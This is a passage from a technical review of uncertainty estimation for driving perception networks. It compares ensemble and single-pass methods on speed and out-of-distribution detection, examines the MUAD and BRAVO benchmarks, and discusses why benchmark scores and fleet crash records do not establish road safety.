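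For ResNet-50 on the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10, training took 2.0 hours, compared with 6.8 hours for a deep ensemble of four networks, and the extra versions added less than 1% to the stored weights. On MUAD, a synthetic driving dataset, the converted network had an FPR95 of 21.7%, compared with 39.4% for a single network and 37.6% for a deep ensemble. It brought no improvement on BDD Anomaly.

But conversion saves little at run time. The final prediction averages over M versions and L draws of the noise, which takes M × L passes per image. With four versions and one draw each, this takes about as much computation as a deep ensemble of four. Conversion suits developers with limited training time or storage, while LDU suits those who need fast predictions.

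### Would one larger network do as well?

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, argue that a single larger network can match an ensemble. In one comparison, an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks and one wider network had the same Brier score, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the right answer. Their scores matched on both CIFAR-10 and a newly collected version of its test set. The two approaches also helped on largely the same images. The correlation between their improvements over a single ResNet-18 was 0.81 on the original test set and 0.76 on the new one.

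Abe and colleagues also examined disagreement among ensemble members, which is supposed to reveal knowledge uncertainty. Members disagree more on shifted images than on familiar ones. But when the researchers compared familiar and shifted images on which the members were equally unsure individually, the members disagreed nearly as much on both. They therefore advise caution in using ensembles to tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart.

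This weakens the case for ensembles as a special source of information, but the larger network still needs a lot of computation. By the formula above with M = 1, doubling a network's width quadruples its weights, adding as many as three extra members would. Abe and colleagues say the choice may depend on the computing budget. Packed-Ensembles does well by that criterion on CIFAR-100, where it beat a single network with 50% more weights.

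Abe and colleagues also tested several efficient ensembles, but not Packed-Ensembles. Their shifted images all belonged to classes in the training data, so they did not test whether a larger network is better at detecting new kinds of object. Some evidence suggests it may not be. In the ImageNet experiments of Laurent and colleagues, a larger version of ResNet-50 with 384 million weights had an FPR95 of 63.9% on textures, compared with 43.7% for Packed-Ensembles with 59 million weights. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, which used softmax confidence for single networks and disagreement for ensembles. Xia and Bouganis (2023), in *Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation*, found the same tendency in another family of networks, where adding a second ensemble member reliably improved detection of new classes but enlarging a single network did not.

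### Cascades and the worst-case delay

Xia and Bouganis also propose reducing the computation an ensemble needs by running the second network only when it could change the decision. Suppose the system accepts predictions above some confidence cut-off and rejects the rest. If the first network's confidence is far from the cut-off, the second network would rarely change the decision, so the computation stops. If it is close, the second network runs too and the system averages the two. Xia and Bouganis define "close" as the 10% of familiar images on either side of the cut-off, so one in five of those images goes through both networks.

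They compared this cascade with Packed-Ensembles on ImageNet, using trained weights that Laurent and colleagues supplied. The first column of results gives the share of predictions a system can accept while keeping the error rate among them at 5%.

| Method | Accepted at 5% error | Average multiply-adds (billions) | Average delay on a server processor | Images per second on a graphics card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
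| Single ResNet-50 | 54.2% | 4.09 | 39.7 ms | 826 |
| Deep ensemble of 2 | 57.5% | 8.18 | 84.2 ms | 439 |
| Cascade of 2 | 57.0% | 4.91 | 50.6 ms | 687 |
| Packed-Ensembles, 4 members | 53.7% | 9.29 | 67.6 ms | 335 |

This is the most damaging result for Packed-Ensembles, which did slightly worse than a single network and ran slower on the graphics card than an ordinary ensemble of two. Xia and Bouganis suggest that ResNet-50 has little spare capacity on a dataset as demanding as ImageNet. The test measures how well a method rejects mistakes on familiar classes, so the result doesn't contradict the good score on textures, but it still matters because a failure monitor has to reject mistakes.

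The cascade keeps nearly all of the ensemble's benefit with about 20% more computation on average. Xia and Bouganis report only average delays, but a car has to be ready for the slowest case. When an image needs both networks, the cascade takes about as long as the full ensemble, around 84 milliseconds in this test, so the car's software must reserve that time for every frame. The cascade would save energy and free the processor for less urgent work, but the car would still need a processor fast enough for the full ensemble.

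The slow cases are also likely to occur together. In some of their tests on new classes, more images than usual fell near the cut-off and the cascade slowed down, which they describe as a general problem for methods that stop early. They could restore the speed by moving the window, but that requires statistics on the images the system receives in use. A car entering an unfamiliar scene might therefore have to run both networks on many frames in a row.

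Segmentation would probably make this worse. Almost every street image has some doubtful pixels, such as those at the edges of objects, so a cascade that decides frame by frame could run the second network nearly all the time. Developers could set a deadline and treat the first network's output as doubtful if time runs out, but then the second network's output would be missing in difficult scenes. Packed-Ensembles and LDU avoid the problem because they do the same amount of computation for every image.

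### Do the members of a cheap ensemble really differ?

An ensemble can also need fewer resources because its members are almost the same network. This may be true of BatchEnsemble, an older method in which all members share one matrix of weights, W. Each member i has two short lists of numbers, rᵢ and sᵢ, which rescale the rows and columns of W. For a simple layer with 64 inputs and 64 outputs, four members need 64 × 64 + 4 × (64 + 64) = 4,608 weights, against 16,384 for four separate layers. The method saves only memory, since each member still has to process the image.

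In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and found that BatchEnsemble behaved much like a single network. Its calibration error was 0.032, compared with 0.034 for a single network and 0.007 for a deep ensemble. On images of house numbers, an entropy-based measure of disagreement between members was 0.010 for BatchEnsemble and 0.277 for the deep ensemble. In a smaller experiment on handwritten digits, the BatchEnsemble members had nearly identical weights and their predictions almost never differed. Zamyatin and colleagues note that BatchEnsemble's inventors reported better results with larger networks and longer training.

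In the same month, Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, reached the opposite conclusion for tables of numbers and time series, where BatchEnsemble matched deep ensembles. They did not test images. In one test they held back extreme cases from training, then had the models predict them. The typical error of a single network rose from about 0.10 to 0.54, while that of BatchEnsemble and the deep ensemble rose only to about 0.18. Even here, BatchEnsemble's members disagreed much less than the deep ensemble's, with disagreement contributing 0.073 to the predicted variance for BatchEnsemble and 0.386 for the deep ensemble. Sharing weights seems to limit disagreement in both studies, but how much harm this does depends on the task.

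Neither study included Packed-Ensembles, whose members have separate weights instead of sharing a common matrix. Laurent and colleagues measured disagreement among its members with the same entropy-based formula. For ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, it was about 0.2 on familiar images and 0.4 on house numbers. These figures can't be compared directly with those for CIFAR-10, which has a tenth as many classes, but near-identical members would have scored close to zero. The main risk for Packed-Ensembles is instead that each member is too small to do its task well, as happened with ResNet-18. No one has tested whether its members would disagree usefully about a mattress on a motorway.

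### Speed on a car's own hardware

The run times reported for these methods were measured on desktop graphics cards and server machines, not on automotive hardware. Laurent and colleagues used an RTX 3090, and Franchi, Yu and colleagues used an RTX 3090 Ti. Xia and Bouganis used a server processor and a data-centre graphics card. The times published for the converted networks in *Make Me a BNN* are training times, in hours.

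The ranking could change on another chip. Switching from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers cut the slowdown of Packed-Ensembles from 2.5 times to 1.7 times, and a chip that handles grouped convolutions badly could cancel the method's advantage over a small deep ensemble. LDU is the safest choice because it adds so little to the original network. Settling the ranking would require running these methods on a car's computer alongside its other software and recording the slowest frames as well as the average.

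## Why do good benchmark scores not show that a model is safe on the road?

Engineers can measure a method's speed in a laboratory. How often a perception model makes mistakes, and how many of them its uncertainty estimate catches, depends on what the car meets, and a test set contains only part of that. Bursuc has a slide about this in his 2024 introduction, headed "From intended to covered domain", and Patrick Pérez used the same slide in his 2023 talk. The intended domain is every situation the car is supposed to handle. The covered domain is what the dataset contains, and that is the one the model actually learns. According to the slide, datasets often have too little of three things:

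- rare objects, and familiar objects in rare poses or with an unusual appearance
- rare arrangements of a scene, including dangerous ones
- disturbances, such as bad weather or a blocked sensor

Test images usually have the same gaps as training images, because researchers take both from the same collection. Cityscapes, a standard dataset for segmentation, consists of photographs from 50 European cities, taken by day and mostly in good weather, as de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues (2023) note in *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*. A high score on Cityscapes means that a network can segment images of another European city on a clear day.

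Two networks with nearly equal scores on Cityscapes can score very differently on other images. In *Your ViT is Secretly an Image Segmentation Model* (2025), one network had an mIoU of 83.3% on Cityscapes and another had 84.2%. On images with bad weather and other disturbances, the first scored 69.4% and the second 77.2%. The gap grew from 0.9 points to 7.8, which nobody could have predicted from the Cityscapes scores.

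### Bold numbers

Bursuc thinks academic publishing makes this worse. In his closing slides from 2023, he wrote that peer review "seems to reward bold numbers", meaning the best result in each column of a table, which authors print in bold. He contrasted a paper that simply announces the best results with one that reports the best results "most of the time" and lists its limitations. He gave no evidence about reviewers' decisions.

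Bursuc suggested combining scores across conditions and metrics as a possible remedy, so that a method can't rank first by doing well on only one of them. His example was the nuScenes Detection Score, which combines how many objects a detector finds with its errors in estimating their position, size, speed and other properties. Researchers first need tests that cover the gaps in existing benchmarks, and he helped build two of them.

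### MUAD: one disturbance at a time

MUAD is a set of 10,413 synthetic driving images that Franchi, Yu and colleagues (2022) introduced in *MUAD*, with Bursuc as third author. The causes of uncertainty are hard to separate in real photographs, because a foggy picture and a clear one usually show different streets, but a renderer lets researchers choose the conditions. The 3,420 training images have normal weather and leave out nine classes, including bicycles, motorcycles, cows and bears. The 6,501 test images form seven sets: normal scenes, normal scenes with the sun overhead, scenes with unknown objects, moderate weather, severe weather, moderate weather with unknown objects, and severe weather with unknown objects.

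Franchi and colleagues treat unknown objects as a source of knowledge uncertainty, which is sound, and weather as a source of data uncertainty, which is doubtful. Fog creates data uncertainty by hiding things, but a network not trained on fog also has knowledge uncertainty, and Bursuc's 2024 slides list such shifts from the training data under that heading. Their dataset, MUAD, therefore separates the causes of errors better than it separates the two kinds of uncertainty.

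It is still useful to measure the effects of unknown objects and severe weather separately. In normal scenes, DeepLab v3+, an ordinary segmentation network, had an mIoU of 68.9% and a calibration error of 0.014. Unknown objects alone lowered its mIoU to 57.3%, while severe weather alone lowered it to 22.5% and raised the calibration error to 0.457. SegFormer-B0, a small transformer network, had almost the same mIoU in normal scenes (69.0%), but in severe weather its mIoU was 30.0% and its calibration error was 0.240.

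In *Towards scalable uncertainty estimation with deterministic methods, and their fair evaluation*, Yu (2023) compared several uncertainty methods on DeepLab v3+, including LDU, the single-pass method from the previous section. These figures come only from images that contain unknown objects. Lower is better for calibration error and FPR95.

| Method | mIoU, clear | mIoU, severe weather | Calibration error, clear | Calibration error, severe weather | FPR95, clear | FPR95, severe weather |
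|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 57.3% | 18.9% | 0.061 | 0.436 | 39.4% | 75.5% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 55.6% | 20.8% | 0.065 | 0.381 | 45.8% | 67.5% |
| Deep ensemble | 58.3% | 20.2% | 0.059 | 0.423 | 37.6% | 72.1% |
| LDU | 58.3% | 21.2% | 0.059 | 0.423 | 35.5% | 64.1% |

Every method failed in severe weather. Even LDU, the best at finding unknown objects, flagged nearly two thirds of the ordinary pixels. The ranking also changed, with Monte Carlo dropout going from the worst detector in clear weather to the second best in severe weather.

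MUAD's images are rendered, and they differ noticeably from real ones. A network trained on MUAD had an mIoU of 16.7% on Cityscapes, compared with 76.8% for one trained on Cityscapes itself. Matching MUAD's colours to those of Cityscapes raised the figure to 32.1%. Franchi and colleagues are encouraged that methods rank similarly on MUAD and on real images, which is the more important property for a test.

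### BRAVO: correct answers and unknown objects

The BRAVO challenge uses more real material. Vu, Valle and colleagues (2024) describe it in *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024*. Bursuc is third author and one of three organisers from valeo.ai. The test images come in six groups:

- real scenes in fog, rain, snow and at night
- real scenes with objects that rarely appear on roads
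- 500 Cityscapes images with artificial raindrops on the lens
- 308 with artificial light flares
- 329 with random backgrounds in place of road and sidewalk
- 656 with painted-in objects from 26 unfamiliar classes

In the first track, teams could train only on Cityscapes, while in the second they could use up to seven driving datasets. For every pixel, a team submitted a class and a confidence value.

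The organisers computed two scores. The "semantic" score, S, covers pixels of familiar classes and combines mIoU, calibration error and four measures of whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. The OOD score, O, combines three measures of whether pixels of unknown objects get low confidence. Each score is the harmonic mean of its measures, after the organisers reverse those for which lower is better. The BRAVO index is the harmonic mean of the two scores, 2SO/(S + O), which stays low if either score is low. An entry with scores of 66.3 and 22.5 gets 33.6, compared with 44.4 under an ordinary average.

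These are results from the first track, with the organisers' baselines at the bottom:

| Entry | Semantic score | OOD score | BRAVO index |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-OOD (Eindhoven) | 69.8 | 88.1 | 77.9 |
| PixOOD (Prague) | 58.7 | 64.0 | 61.2 |
| Ensemble (McGill) | 64.3 | 58.2 | 61.1 |
| PhyFea (Bologna and Zurich) | 66.3 | 22.5 | 33.6 |
| SegFormer-B5, baseline | 45.3 | 49.2 | 47.1 |
| ObsNet, baseline | 51.5 | 40.5 | 45.3 |

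The Eindhoven team won with a simple design. They added a single linear layer to DINOv2, a vision foundation model trained on a vast set of unlabelled images, and trained the result on Cityscapes. ObsNet, the observer network that Bursuc co-designed, did worse overall than an ordinary network's confidence scores, although it was better at ranking mistakes on familiar classes.

### What a combined score hides

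PixOOD and the McGill ensemble have nearly the same index, even though PixOOD is better at detecting unknown objects and the ensemble is better on familiar classes. A car maker that already had a good detector for unknown objects would want the ensemble, but could not tell this from the index.

A variant of the Eindhoven network, which used the largest version of DINOv2 and a more elaborate output stage, Mask2Former, shows a larger loss of information. It had the highest mIoU of the team's networks, 78.2%, and an FPR95 for unknown objects of 4.5%, against 12.9% for the winner. But its index was only 64.5, because its confidence scores separated right from wrong answers poorly on familiar classes. A cut-off that kept 95% of the right pixels also let through 63.6% of the wrong ones, compared with 38.8% for the winner. Whether that makes it a worse choice depends on what else in the car can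 catch those mistakes.

Across all submissions, the semantic and OOD scores had a correlation of −0.05, so knowing one would not help predict the other. Combining them into one index makes sense for picking the winner of a contest, but for a safety decision, engineers need the separate scores and a minimum for each. The index also doesn't account for consequences, since a wrong pixel on a distant wall counts as much as one on a child. Bursuc's remedy discourages researchers from reporting only their best result, but it also gives them another single score to highlight.

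### Generating the missing scenes

Photographing rare events is slow, and staging some of them would be dangerous. In the same 2023 slides, Bursuc proposed editing ordinary street photographs with image-generating models. His examples, which he credits to Matthieu Cord and colleagues, add a baby crossing the street, litter, or an old woman who has fallen in the road. Other edits change the whole picture to heavy snow or to a street in India. He pointed out that the original labels remain valid after a change of weather or place, which avoids repeating the labelling, the most expensive part of the work.

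That is only partly true. One of Bursuc's examples is "Heavy fog, zero visibility". If fog hides a pedestrian, the label "pedestrian" is still correct, but no network using only camera images could predict it, and the right output would be high uncertainty. BRAVO's organisers handled a similar problem by excluding pixels behind the brightest part of a flare when they scored familiar classes.

BRAVO also gives some evidence that artificial tests can predict real results. Across submissions, results with artificial raindrops had a correlation of 0.80 with results in real rain, and results on painted-in objects had a correlation of 0.69 with results on real odd objects. Many submissions came from the same teams, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that edited images are good enough to screen out weak models. Results in real rain had a correlation of −0.04 with results on real odd objects,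 so a test of one gap can't replace a test of another. Even with better image models, generated scenes can only test situations that somebody has thought of.

### Are bigger models enough?

Bursuc asked in 2024 whether bigger models would be overconfident or fail to generalise, and which data to add. The Eindhoven team's experiments bear on both questions, because they changed one thing at a time:

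| Network | Semantic score | OOD score | BRAVO index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, ordinary pre-training | 62.8 | 47.6 | 54.1 |
| Small, DINOv2 | 69.1 | 70.6 | 69.9 |
| Base, DINOv2 | 70.5 | 81.4 | 75.5 |
| Large, DINOv2 | 70.8 | 84.8 | 77.2 |
| Giant, DINOv2 | 70.0 | 83.4 | 76.1 |

Pre-training a network of the same size on far more images raised the index by almost 16 points. Increasing the network's size also helped, mostly with unknown objects, but the gains stopped at the large version. Vu and colleagues conclude that the field may need to work more on robust foundation models, and add that larger models show no clear benefit.

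More driving data didn't help much either. The best entry in the second track scored 62.6, far below the winner of the first. Different teams entered the two tracks, so that comparison is rough, but one version of PixOOD ran in both, and its score rose only from 59.4 to 60.8. The images that improved scores were the ones used to train DINOv2, which its makers had not collected for driving.

De Jorge and colleagues had reached a more pessimistic conclusion a year earlier. They trained older networks (ResNets) and newer ones, mostly transformers, on Cityscapes and tested them on streets in India and in bad weather. In bad weather, segmentation errors roughly doubled for the newer networks and tripled for the ResNets, compared with Cityscapes. Calibration error grew about fortyfold for both. The newer networks were better than the ResNets at assigning lower confidence to their mistakes than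 to their correct predictions in bad weather, but worse at this on Cityscapes.

A small ResNet-18 was best at distinguishing whole images of unfamiliar places or weather from Cityscapes images, and more accurate networks did worse. This result is less alarming than it sounds, because the test counts high confidence on an Indian street as a failure even when the network handles that street well and its confidence is partly justified. BRAVO instead tests for low confidence on objects that the network has no class for, where any confident answer is wrong.

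The two studies' findings also differ on calibration. The DINOv2 networks with a linear layer had calibration errors of only 0.017 to 0.025 on BRAVO's disturbed images. But the small network with ordinary pre-training also had an error of 0.017, so DINOv2 can't be the whole explanation, and the Eindhoven team didn't offer one. De Jorge and colleagues found a partial remedy in temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by a number T before softmax. With T = 2, the scores 4, 1 and 0 give a top confidence of 0.74 instead of 0.94. A single T tuned on Cityscapes helped little in bad weather, but a small extra network that set T separately for each pixel helped much more and made mistakes in those conditions easier to detect.

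Later results are mixed. In *Your ViT is Secretly an Image Segmentation Model*, the network that lost only 7 points was built on DINOv2, while the one that lost 14 was not, which supports Vu and colleagues. Detection of unknown objects has improved sharply. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis, 2025) reports an average false positive rate of 2.5% on five standard benchmarks, with almost no extra computation. In an image of two million pixels, that is still about 50,000 false alarms, though software could discard many of the scattered ones.

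Smith and Ferrie (2026), who had entered the McGill ensemble in BRAVO, did not find the same advantage for DINOv2 in *U-SEG*. When they trained networks on either Cityscapes or a simulated dataset and tested them on the other, performance collapsed, and DINOv2 was not clearly more robust than its two rivals, though they had difficulty training it. Uncertainty methods did not reliably beat a plain network on any combination of dataset and network, and Smith and Ferrie doubt that any of these methods will generalise unless developers check it under the conditions of use. In *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation* (2026), averaging predictions over altered copies of each image gave the best mIoU in artificial fog, but notably worse calibration.

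Bursuc's doubt about size alone therefore remains justified. Pre-training has improved robustness more than he suggested in his question, but a good score under one condition still doesn't reliably predict a good score under another.

### What a fleet on the road adds

A company that runs driverless cars can also compare their crash rate per mile with that of human drivers on similar roads. Suppose a fleet of driverless taxis covers 200 million miles with far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, but several of the cars enter a stretch of freeway closed for construction, without hurting anyone. Despite the reassuring crash rate, a regulator could reasonably keep the cars off freeways.

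A fleet's driving record reflects how often situations occur in real traffic and how much harm errors cause, which benchmarks leave out. It also covers the whole car, so a camera error does no damage if another sensor or a cautious planner compensates for it. The car's actions change what its sensors record next, whereas a benchmark image stays the same regardless of the network's output. Simulators built from recorded drives, which Bursuc's 2023 slides list among the newer tools, bring some of these conditions into testing.

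But a fleet also has a covered domain, which is the places, speeds and weather in which the company operates. An event that happens once in 100 million miles would occur only about twice in 200 million. The freeway incidents in the example would not change the injury figure, since nobody was hurt. They belong to the second gap on Bursuc's slide, rare arrangements of a scene.

Such a record also would not isolate the effect of uncertainty estimates. The low crash rate could come from better sensors, detailed maps, careful planning or all three. To measure what the estimates contributed, the company would need a comparison fleet that drove the same streets with them switched off. The freeway incidents would be ambiguous too. The perception software might have missed the barriers with high confidence, which is the failure Bursuc warns about, or it might have recognised them correctly while the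 planner chose the wrong route.
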